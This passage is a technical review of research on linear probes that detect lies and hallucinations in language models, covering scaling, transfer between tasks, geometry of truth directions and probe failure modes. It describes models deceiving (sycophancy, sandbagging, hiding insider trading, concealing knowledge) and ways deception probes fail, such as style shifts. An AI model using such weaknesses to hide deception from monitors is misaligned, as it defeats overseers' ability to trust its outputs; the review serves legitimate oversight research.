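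Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared models of different sizes within the same family. They trained linear probes as lie detectors on the middle layers of Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Larger models gave stronger detectors. They then used the detectors to decide which training examples a trusted reviewer should check. With the detectors set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, 34% of the smallest Llama model's responses after training were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% for the largest. These percentages also depend on how each model responds to the training, so they don't directly measure how well the probes work.

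Their probes still did worse on datasets they were not trained on. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained and tested on the same dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama 70B, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen 32B, the rate rose from 1.9% with the same-dataset probe to between 43% and 67% with probes trained on other datasets.

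*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of sizes, using four Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. System prompts told the models to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, and logistic regression probes read the last token of the reply. The AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. Small neural network probes did no better, so on this task the signal was already linear in the 1-billion-parameter model, which left no room for it to become more linear in the larger models.

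When the models wrote in eight different styles, including pirate speech and Shakespearean English, Kumar found that the lie probes' average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROCs on the other four were 0.979 and 0.983. The larger model had a usable signal all along, but its first probe had learned something that accompanied that signal only in plain prose, so the first result doesn't show that lie probes get more fragile with scale.

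Kumar also concludes that deception is not a single linear direction, which seems to contradict the near-perfect results of the linear probes. Part of the evidence is that a probe limited to one dimension reached AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that probe used the dimension along which the data vary most, which may not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. Each logistic regression probe also used a single direction and did far better. Probes trained on one kind of deception also transferred poorly to other kinds, even after allowing for differences in the best layer. This is stronger evidence against a general deception direction, but each kind of lie could still have its own direction.

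Kumar's most useful test for the comparison with hallucination checked whether a lie probe only detects uncertainty, since such a probe might also pick up wrong guesses. Kumar measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of possible next token i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The correlation between entropy and the probe's score was at most 0.454, and removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict changed the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

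This is strong evidence that these probes don't depend on entropy. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty in general, because a model can have low entropy over its next tokens and still represent uncertainty about whether the fact they state is right. The probes may not depend on lying either. Kumar found that the model had answered correctly, despite the instruction to lie, in 29–41% of the cases labeled deceptive. An AUROC near 1 on such labels suggests that the probe was detecting the instruction.

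By contrast, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) conclude in *Seamless Deception* that larger models are better at hiding what they know. They trained classifiers to detect this concealment. The classifiers beat human evaluators on smaller models but did not generalize reliably to new topics or new types of model.

### Hallucination probes and model size

There is less evidence on hallucination probes. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the usual historical reference, asked models for the probability that their own answers were true and found that this self-evaluation improved with size. But that method uses the model's output. When Lee and colleagues applied it to their supplied texts, its average AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.95 for their linear probe.

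Lee and colleagues also have the clearest result on size. Across 25 models from five families, the AUROC of their probes was 0.86 to 0.91 for models below 2 billion parameters and close to 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B. Every model read the same texts, so the sizes are easy to compare. But the direction their probes used did not carry over to a model's own answers, so the trend mainly reflects how well larger models recognize other people's false statements.

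*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) also had models read text they had not written, and found almost no effect of size. It compared seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and their AUROCs differed by only 2.3 percentage points. Larger Qwen and Gemma models did slightly better than smaller ones, but a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion (0.824 against 0.819). Across families, size did not predict performance. The main benchmark, RAGTruth, consists of answers based on supplied documents, so a small model can find many errors by comparing the answer with the documents, without knowing the facts.

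*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports no measurable hallucination signal in models with fewer than about 400 million parameters, so probes may have nothing to detect in the smallest models. In Pythia-160M, the AUROC was 0.481 at the first position and never rose above 0.583. The signal appeared somewhere between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At about 7 billion parameters, the probe worked clearly better at the first position than four tokens later in Qwen2.5-7B, but position made almost no difference in Pythia-6.9B.

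*ICR Probe* (2025) describes its method, which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, as largely independent of scale because it beat Azaria and Mitchell's classifier by 3.8% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 3.9% in a 14-billion-parameter one. But both methods could have improved with size, so the similar leads don't show that the method's own performance is independent of scale.

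A model's own mistakes are also hard to compare across sizes because they change as the model grows. A small model gets many questions wrong by guessing. A large model answers most of those correctly, and a greater share of its remaining errors may be misconceptions that it repeats every time. Orgad and colleagues' probes were worst at detecting this kind of error. A hallucination probe could therefore have the same AUROC in both models even if the large model represented correctness better. Lie detection avoids this problem by keeping only questions that the model can answer.

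## Shared and local truth directions

A truth probe may fail on a new dataset because the model represents truth differently there, or because the probe's training data did not separate a shared truth signal from other features. Marks and Tegmark's results with number comparisons suggest a shared signal, because adding the opposite statements to the training data improved transfer even to Spanish vocabulary. Orgad and colleagues inferred separate signals when their probes failed to transfer between tasks.

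Two studies directly addressed whether language models use the same boundary between true and false across tasks, and they reached opposite conclusions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found signs of a single shared boundary. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that each task has its own.

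### Training on 41 datasets

Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and grouped them into 17 tasks. They trained probes on 14 of the tasks, which included 41 datasets, and tested them on the other three: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Their main model was LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that benchmark but 54% accurate on the test tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test tasks to 69%, and a difference-of-means probe reached 70%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct was 65% accurate. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the improvement came from the variety of datasets, not the number of examples from each.

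This is real transfer, because no test task contributed training data. But 70% is modest, and adding training examples from the test datasets raised logistic regression to 79%. The "single boundary" also combines the outputs of several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than using one hidden state. Liu and colleagues tested all 1,024 heads and joined the outputs of those that worked best on the various training datasets, so a head that helps with only a few tasks can still contribute.

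Another weakness is that none of the false answers were the probed model's own mistakes. Some were wrong options from multiple-choice questions, but for datasets that supply only correct answers, such as TriviaQA, GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the false ones. A probe could partly succeed on these by recognizing GPT-4 Turbo's style.

### Seven tasks and the model's own answers

Azizian and colleagues trained correctness probes on the model's own answers, with a separate probe for each of seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions but lost a lot of accuracy between most other pairs of datasets.

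Training on a wider variety of tasks didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then used the seventh task's labels to find the weighted sum of the other six directions that best fitted that task. Even this fell short, as did a more complex detector that combined 16 small neural networks. Six tasks are far fewer than Liu and colleagues' 14, so training on more tasks might have worked better.

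Their geometric evidence is weaker. They measured the cosine between each pair of directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most of the cosines were below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of 0, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be far larger than expected by chance.

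They also found that one probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven separate probes, and that adding the seven directions together worked about equally well. The second result doesn't show that the directions are orthogonal. The researchers argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other when added, but directions that point the same way reinforce each other.

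A probe direction that works on every training task may just be a sum of local directions, not a signal that the tasks share. Suppose truth moves hidden states by (1,0) in geography and by (0,1) in arithmetic, and nothing else varies. A probe with the direction (1,1) classifies statements in both subjects perfectly, although a probe trained on either subject is useless on the other. To find a shared signal, researchers have to test probes on a task that they left out of training. Liu and colleagues' probes had some success on this test, but most of Azizian and colleagues' did poorly.

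The two studies may not even conflict, because Liu and colleagues studied supplied text and Azizian and colleagues studied the model's own output.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are right, because a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some in several and some in only one. They call this the "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis" and tested it on ten datasets, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 of 80.

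Five of the datasets cover different kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for all but the ethical dataset, and the researchers placed them in the model's reply. Three more datasets come from earlier deception tests, in which the model had a reason to hide insider trading, underperform on purpose or lie while playing a role.

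The ninth dataset covers sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a short biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the expert's answer with cases where the expert favored the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

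The tenth, called expectation-inverted, places true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones, although true statements are not lies in the usual sense.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset | Above 0.95 |
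| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All ten datasets | Each dataset | About as high as the best single-dataset probe |

The 0.28 is partly a result of the labels, because the expectation-inverted probe learned to score false statements as honest and so ranks ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, which suggests that it learned something related to literal truth. The ordinary probe scores about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, where it should score near 0 if it read only literal truth and near 1 if it read compliance with the user's request. The instruction to be dishonest seems to change the hidden states enough that the ordinary truth direction no longer separates the statements.

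The sycophancy result may reflect persuasion rather than an undetected lie. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident, which would also happen if the expert had sometimes persuaded it. If the model then represented the expert's answer as true, it wasn't lying, and a truth probe should not flag it. Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had originally been confident and, in a second version, only those where it had been correct. Both gave similar results. This makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an expert's opinion could change a confident answer too.

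Training on all ten datasets restored good performance on all of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist. They do exist in the weak sense that one direction can serve all ten datasets, but the example with geography and arithmetic shows that such a direction need not reflect anything the datasets have in common. Ying and colleagues suggest later in the paper that general directions may be combinations of local ones.

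None of the ten datasets compares a model's correct answers with its honest mistakes, so the study doesn't test hallucinations directly. Azizian and colleagues' datasets contain such mistakes but no lies, so neither study can show how close a hallucination direction is to a lie direction.

### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions equally, even those in which the hidden states hardly vary. A probe's weight on such a dimension has little effect on its scores, so training barely constrains that weight. Most dimensions in Ying and colleagues' data are like this, so two probes can give nearly the same scores and still have a cosine close to zero.

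To correct for this, they weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For example, the directions (1,5) and (1,−5) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But suppose the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine is then (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6. The two probes' scores mostly agree because both probes give the same weight to the first number, which varies much more than the second.

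The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is why it predicts transfer. If probe B was trained on the test domain and separates true from false well, any probe whose scores rise and fall with B's will also do well there. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

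Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived this relationship mathematically. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the typical spread of scores within each class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the classes are equally large, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine with that probe is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities level off as s grows, at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

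| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

These formulas convert an AUROC of 0.55 to a weighted cosine of about 0.1, and an AUROC of 0.28 to about −0.4. The truth probes are almost unrelated to the probes for the two special kinds of lying, and moderately opposed to the expectation-inverted probe.

The relationship held in three models, at several layers and on 24 datasets, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. In the worst condition, the R² for the ordinary cosine was 0.06. Some of these datasets involved classifying text by gender or other properties unrelated to truth, so the near-perfect fit is a property of linear probes, not evidence for any theory of truth in language models. The fit is weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires labeled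 examples from the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will miss a kind of lie for which nobody has data.

Azizian and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between probes correlated with transfer at only 0.59, which means it explained about 35% of the variation. They attributed the failed transfer to the low cosines, but probes can transfer well even when the ordinary cosine between them is low.

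Armstrong and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correctness direction from the ARC-Challenge science questions had a cosine below 0.16 with the one from MMLU's biology questions. They conclude that the model keeps different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces. Yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on the biology questions by 20 percentage points over baseline, while the biology direction gave no improvement. The biology direction came from only 10 to 30 questions, so noise could explain much of the low cosine. The ARC direction also lowered accuracy on a sentence-completion test by 11 to 27 points in three models, which is better evidence for separate signals.

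### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate general and local directions by removing them from the hidden states. They adapted iterative nullspace projection, the method of repeated removal that Boxo and colleagues had applied to deception:

1. Train a probe on all ten datasets together and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Replace each hidden state x with x − (v·x)v. This sets the state's position along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.
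3. Train a new probe on the altered states and repeat. The researchers removed five general directions in this way.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets, to remove directions that only some domains share. This took out three more directions for one group of truth types and six for definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
5. Train probes on each dataset separately, and extract four local directions from each.

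The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. Each local direction was accurate on its own dataset and mostly close to chance on the others.

Some directions work on only one dataset, but they may not represent a local kind of truth. Gemini wrote most of the false statements by altering true ones, and any pattern in its changes to one dataset would also produce a direction that works only there. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written text may contain such patterns.

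A second removal method, LEACE, changes the hidden states as little as possible while making the average state for true statements in a chosen domain equal to the average for false ones. No linear probe can then do better than guessing in that domain. Ying and colleagues applied LEACE to one domain at a time and retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own domains and on some others, but failed completely on certain domains where they had worked before. Which domains these were depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. This supports partial sharing, because if all domains relied on one common direction, erasing it for one should have damaged performance on all of them.

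### How many directions there are

The procedure in the main text gives 5 + 3 + 6 = 14 shared directions. Adding four local directions for each of the ten datasets brings the total to 54. However, one figure in the paper's appendix lists 22 shared directions, and another refers to 21.

None of these totals measures how many truth directions the model has, because the researchers chose when to stop removing directions. The method can also overcount, for the same reason that Boxo and colleagues' count of deception directions can. LEACE needs to remove only one dimension to make a single domain unreadable to linear probes.

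"Low-dimensional" therefore fairly describes truth within one dataset, where the difference between two averages always lies along a single direction. Across several kinds of truth and deception, the evidence suggests more than one or two partly overlapping directions. The two-dimensional subspace that Bürger and colleagues found describes plain factual statements and their negations, and may not apply when a model is flattering an expert. A set of 54 directions would be large for data that effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions, even though the full space has 8,192.

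### Chat training and steering

Some of the separation between truth and sycophancy seems to arise when a base model is trained as a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama 70B and 0.59 for Llama 8B. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the probes were trained with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

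Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish this, because chat training changes both the behavior and the hidden states, and either change could occur without causing the other. Transfer was also fairly weak to begin with.

The researchers tested whether models use these directions by steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Adding a local direction at layer 15 increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

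Both effects are small. An increase of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and a decrease of 0.07 makes it about 7% less likely. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favored the correct answer and close to zero where it favored the wrong one, so local directions strengthened correct answers but did little to correct mistakes.

The model may use local directions, and the general one may be only a convenient summary for a probe. Or the test may have suited the local directions better, since many of them came from factual statements. The general direction also reflected sycophancy data, and the local direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The result doesn't contradict the much larger steering effects that Marks and Tegmark found, because they changed a model's verdict on whether a statement was true, not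 its choice between two names.

### Different probes for different deceptions

If deception is also partly local, a developer might do better with several specialized lie probes than with one general probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They built on the Apollo probe but wrote separate pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment, forgery and overt lies. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

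The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Using the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the original. The largest gain was on a part of the MASK benchmark that pressures models to misstate facts they otherwise state correctly. The original probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

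The 0.797 figure overestimates what a user would get, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The highest of 16 scores will usually beat the average partly by luck. To check this, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, so luck explains only part of the advantage.

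Knowing the type of deception in advance helped less consistently. On artificial datasets for each of the 16 types, the probe for that type beat the original probe in 12 cases but was among the three best in only eight. Many of the probes also gave similar scores. Natarajan and colleagues sorted them into four clusters, one containing only the probe for counterfeiting. The 16 types therefore seem to correspond to fewer than 16 signals.

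In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the set of facts in the replies explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But, like the Apollo probe, they may respond only to the role or situation described in the instructions. The team's original probe, for example, flagged harmless fiction.

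There is better evidence that spontaneous deception, which no one has asked for, shares a component with instructed deception. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that either instructed it to deceive or only gave it an incentive to. The directions for the two settings had an ordinary cosine of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.98 balanced accuracy on instructed deception. The best result for training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception was 0.89, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself.

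The probes transferred poorly when they also had to identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed deception correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. For steering, however, the instructed direction was more effective. On a scale from 0 to 100, it raised the average fabrication score in the incentive scenarios from 6 to 85, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous deception.

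## False answers that are recalled like facts

Orgad and colleagues' probes had most trouble with mistakes that a model repeats nearly every time. A model may produce these mistakes the same way it produces correct answers. For example, Cheang and colleagues count "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as true and "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" as false, and suggest that both draw on one association between Obama and Chicago. (Obama worked in Chicago but studied elsewhere, and the example still works with "worked".) A probe that detects a recalled association would label both sentences true.

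### Blocking attention from the name

To test this idea, Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed the prompts, always choosing the most probable next token.

The researchers then blocked attention from the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

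JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

Suppose only two names are possible. If blocking the attention changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If they change only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.01 bits.

The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer above this threshold an associated hallucination, because it depends heavily on the person named. They call any other wrong answer an unassociated hallucination. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its wrong answers were associated. Mistral's numbers were similar.

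### From the name to the answer

Earlier work by Geva and colleagues had described how models recall a fact in three stages. Early layers add stored information to the hidden states at the subject's name, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token of the prompt, and later layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues measured each stage in LLaMA's 32 layers:

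| Stage | Measure | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Length of the hidden state, relative to correct answers | 1 | About 1 | As low as 0.95 |
| Attention | Size of the name's contribution to the last token | Large | Large | Smaller |
| Last token, layer 25 | Average cosine between states in the same group | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |

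In the early layers, the cosine similarity between last-token states is about 0.9 in all three groups because the prompts share the same few templates. Information about each person then moves the states apart, but less so for unassociated errors, where the model adds little information about the person. The model's predictions are also spread over many possible names for unassociated errors but concentrated for associated errors and correct answers.

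Fame accounts for much of the difference. Cheang and colleagues grouped the people by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors about the people users are most likely to ask about.

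### Detecting and refusing the two kinds of error

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two scores that don't use hidden states, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the person. The table gives AUROCs:

| What the detector reads | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
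|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

An ordinary benchmark can hide this gap. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones, its AUROC over all of LLaMA's errors would be 0.89, because 84% of them are unassociated.

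The last-token probe may understate what hidden states contain. It reads the final layer, but most of the probes in earlier sections worked best nearer the middle. It also appears to read the end of the prompt, before the model has written the answer, while Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer.

Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had produced associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). After training on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

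### How much the sorting explains

These results are partly circular. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they depended strongly on attention from the name, then found that attention from the name mattered for them. They acknowledge this, and reply that corrupting the hidden states at the name or at the last token also strongly changed the output for associated errors and correct answers. They had not used either intervention for sorting.

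The reply only partly answers the objection. Information about the person reaches the last token through attention, so an answer that changes when attention is blocked should also change when the name's hidden states are corrupted. What the last token holds about the person also depends on that attention. The popularity data and the length of the hidden-state vectors at the name are better evidence because the sorting did not determine either of them.

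The sorting is less of a problem for the detection results, where it works as a control. If probes mostly detect how strongly an answer depends on the person named, they should fail on errors that depend on that person as strongly as correct answers do. They largely fail on these errors, which supports the claim that recall is a large part of the signal.

But the control isn't exact, so the remaining AUROC of 0.69 is hard to interpret. Every associated error lies above the average dependence of correct answers, while correct answers lie on both sides of it. Suppose half of them lie below. A probe that measured dependence perfectly, and treated high dependence as a sign of error, would rank every associated error correctly against that half. If it did no better than chance against the other half, its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The 0.69 could therefore come entirely from recall.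 Matching each associated error with a correct answer of equal dependence would remove this problem.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted errors without looking inside the model. They sampled 15 further answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia:

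| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Tan and colleagues' probes also did worse on the errors that look most like recalled facts, so this gap does not depend on Cheang and colleagues' way of sorting. But the probes remained well above chance, even on a new set of questions. Tan and colleagues used small neural networks, chose the best layer and read the hidden states after the answer, and each of these choices may have helped. Hidden states seem to contain more information about confident mistakes than Cheang and colleagues' probes recovered, although some of that information may be about the kind of question rather than whether the answer is true.

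Larger models may not make fewer self-consistent errors. In the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as model size increased, while other errors became much rarer.

### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Uncertainty could explain why unassociated errors are easy to detect. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate uncertainty from correctness. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions and measured the entropy of the probabilities over the four options. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

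They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features chosen from many thousands. They found features of uncertainty by comparing uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones, and features of error by comparing confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. Some features, which can be called mixed, were more active for both uncertain correct answers and confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones.

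| Features in Llama | Number found | Effect of switching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | Accuracy fell by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| Error only | 255 | 68% of those tested had almost no effect on accuracy |
| Mixed | 102 | Switching off 55 together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% |

The features that marked only error were also close to chance at predicting whether an answer was correct. Three mixed features from layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 from output entropy alone. Switching off the 55 mixed features cut average entropy by 75% but improved accuracy by only 1.1 points, so it mainly made the model more confident.

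Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. The evidence for distinct uncertainty features is good, but the error-only features may partly be noise. They tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, which produces many chance findings. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category, and most of the others became mixed. A linear probe can also combine many weak features, so the failure of individual features does not rule out a direction for error. Still, their results show no sign of a strong error signal independent of confidence.

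### Whether a model's own states hold something special

If a probe detects what a particular model can recall, it should work better on that model's hidden states than on another's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states at the end of the question or another model's.

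On the full test sets, another model's states predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as its own states did, for two of the three models in factual tasks and for all three in mathematics. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma's states could predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's.

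Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on the model's own states now did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew with depth. There was no such advantage for mathematics at any depth.

The factual advantage is small. When the comparison included a larger Qwen model, Gemma's gain on trivia was 0.034, or 6.8% of the distance from the best other model's score to a perfect one. This implies AUROCs of about 0.50 for the other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The test also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because any information about its own success gives the wrong prediction whenever the two models disagree. The result shows that hidden states carry some information specific to one model,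 but probably less than the gain suggests.

That information may not be about truth, because models also differ in which people and places they have learned about. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses...", and trained probes on the model's states for that text. These probes kept 54–75% of the original above-chance performance on the three factual datasets. They performed at chance on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose nouns reveal little about how hard the calculation is. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets the internal signal it measures as familiarity rather than truth.

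All these probes read only the question, so they can show whether a model is likely to know the answer, but not whether its hidden states at the answer reveal a mistake.

### Reading one model's answers with another

An observer model reads text that a different model wrote. The observer's hidden states can contain the writer's confidence or process of recall only as far as these show in the text. But the observer also has its own stored associations, which the text can match or contradict.

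In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Another AI model supplied the labels by searching the web. Across five models, a probe usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal AUROC when run on a different model's answers. The training also made small changes to the model's layers, so these were not purely linear probes.

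Obeso and colleagues infer that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that do not depend on the model. The probes could also be detecting unfamiliarity, because a name that one model invents will usually be unknown to other models too. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because such text contains true facts that a smaller model reading it has not learned. Both patterns would appear if the model reading the text checked it against what it has stored.

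Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had an observer model read some source passages, a question and a finished answer. They averaged the model's middle-layer states over the answer's tokens and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the answer contained anything the passages did not support. With four observers, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 on answers from six models. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer was unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728, though this used a single untuned prompt.

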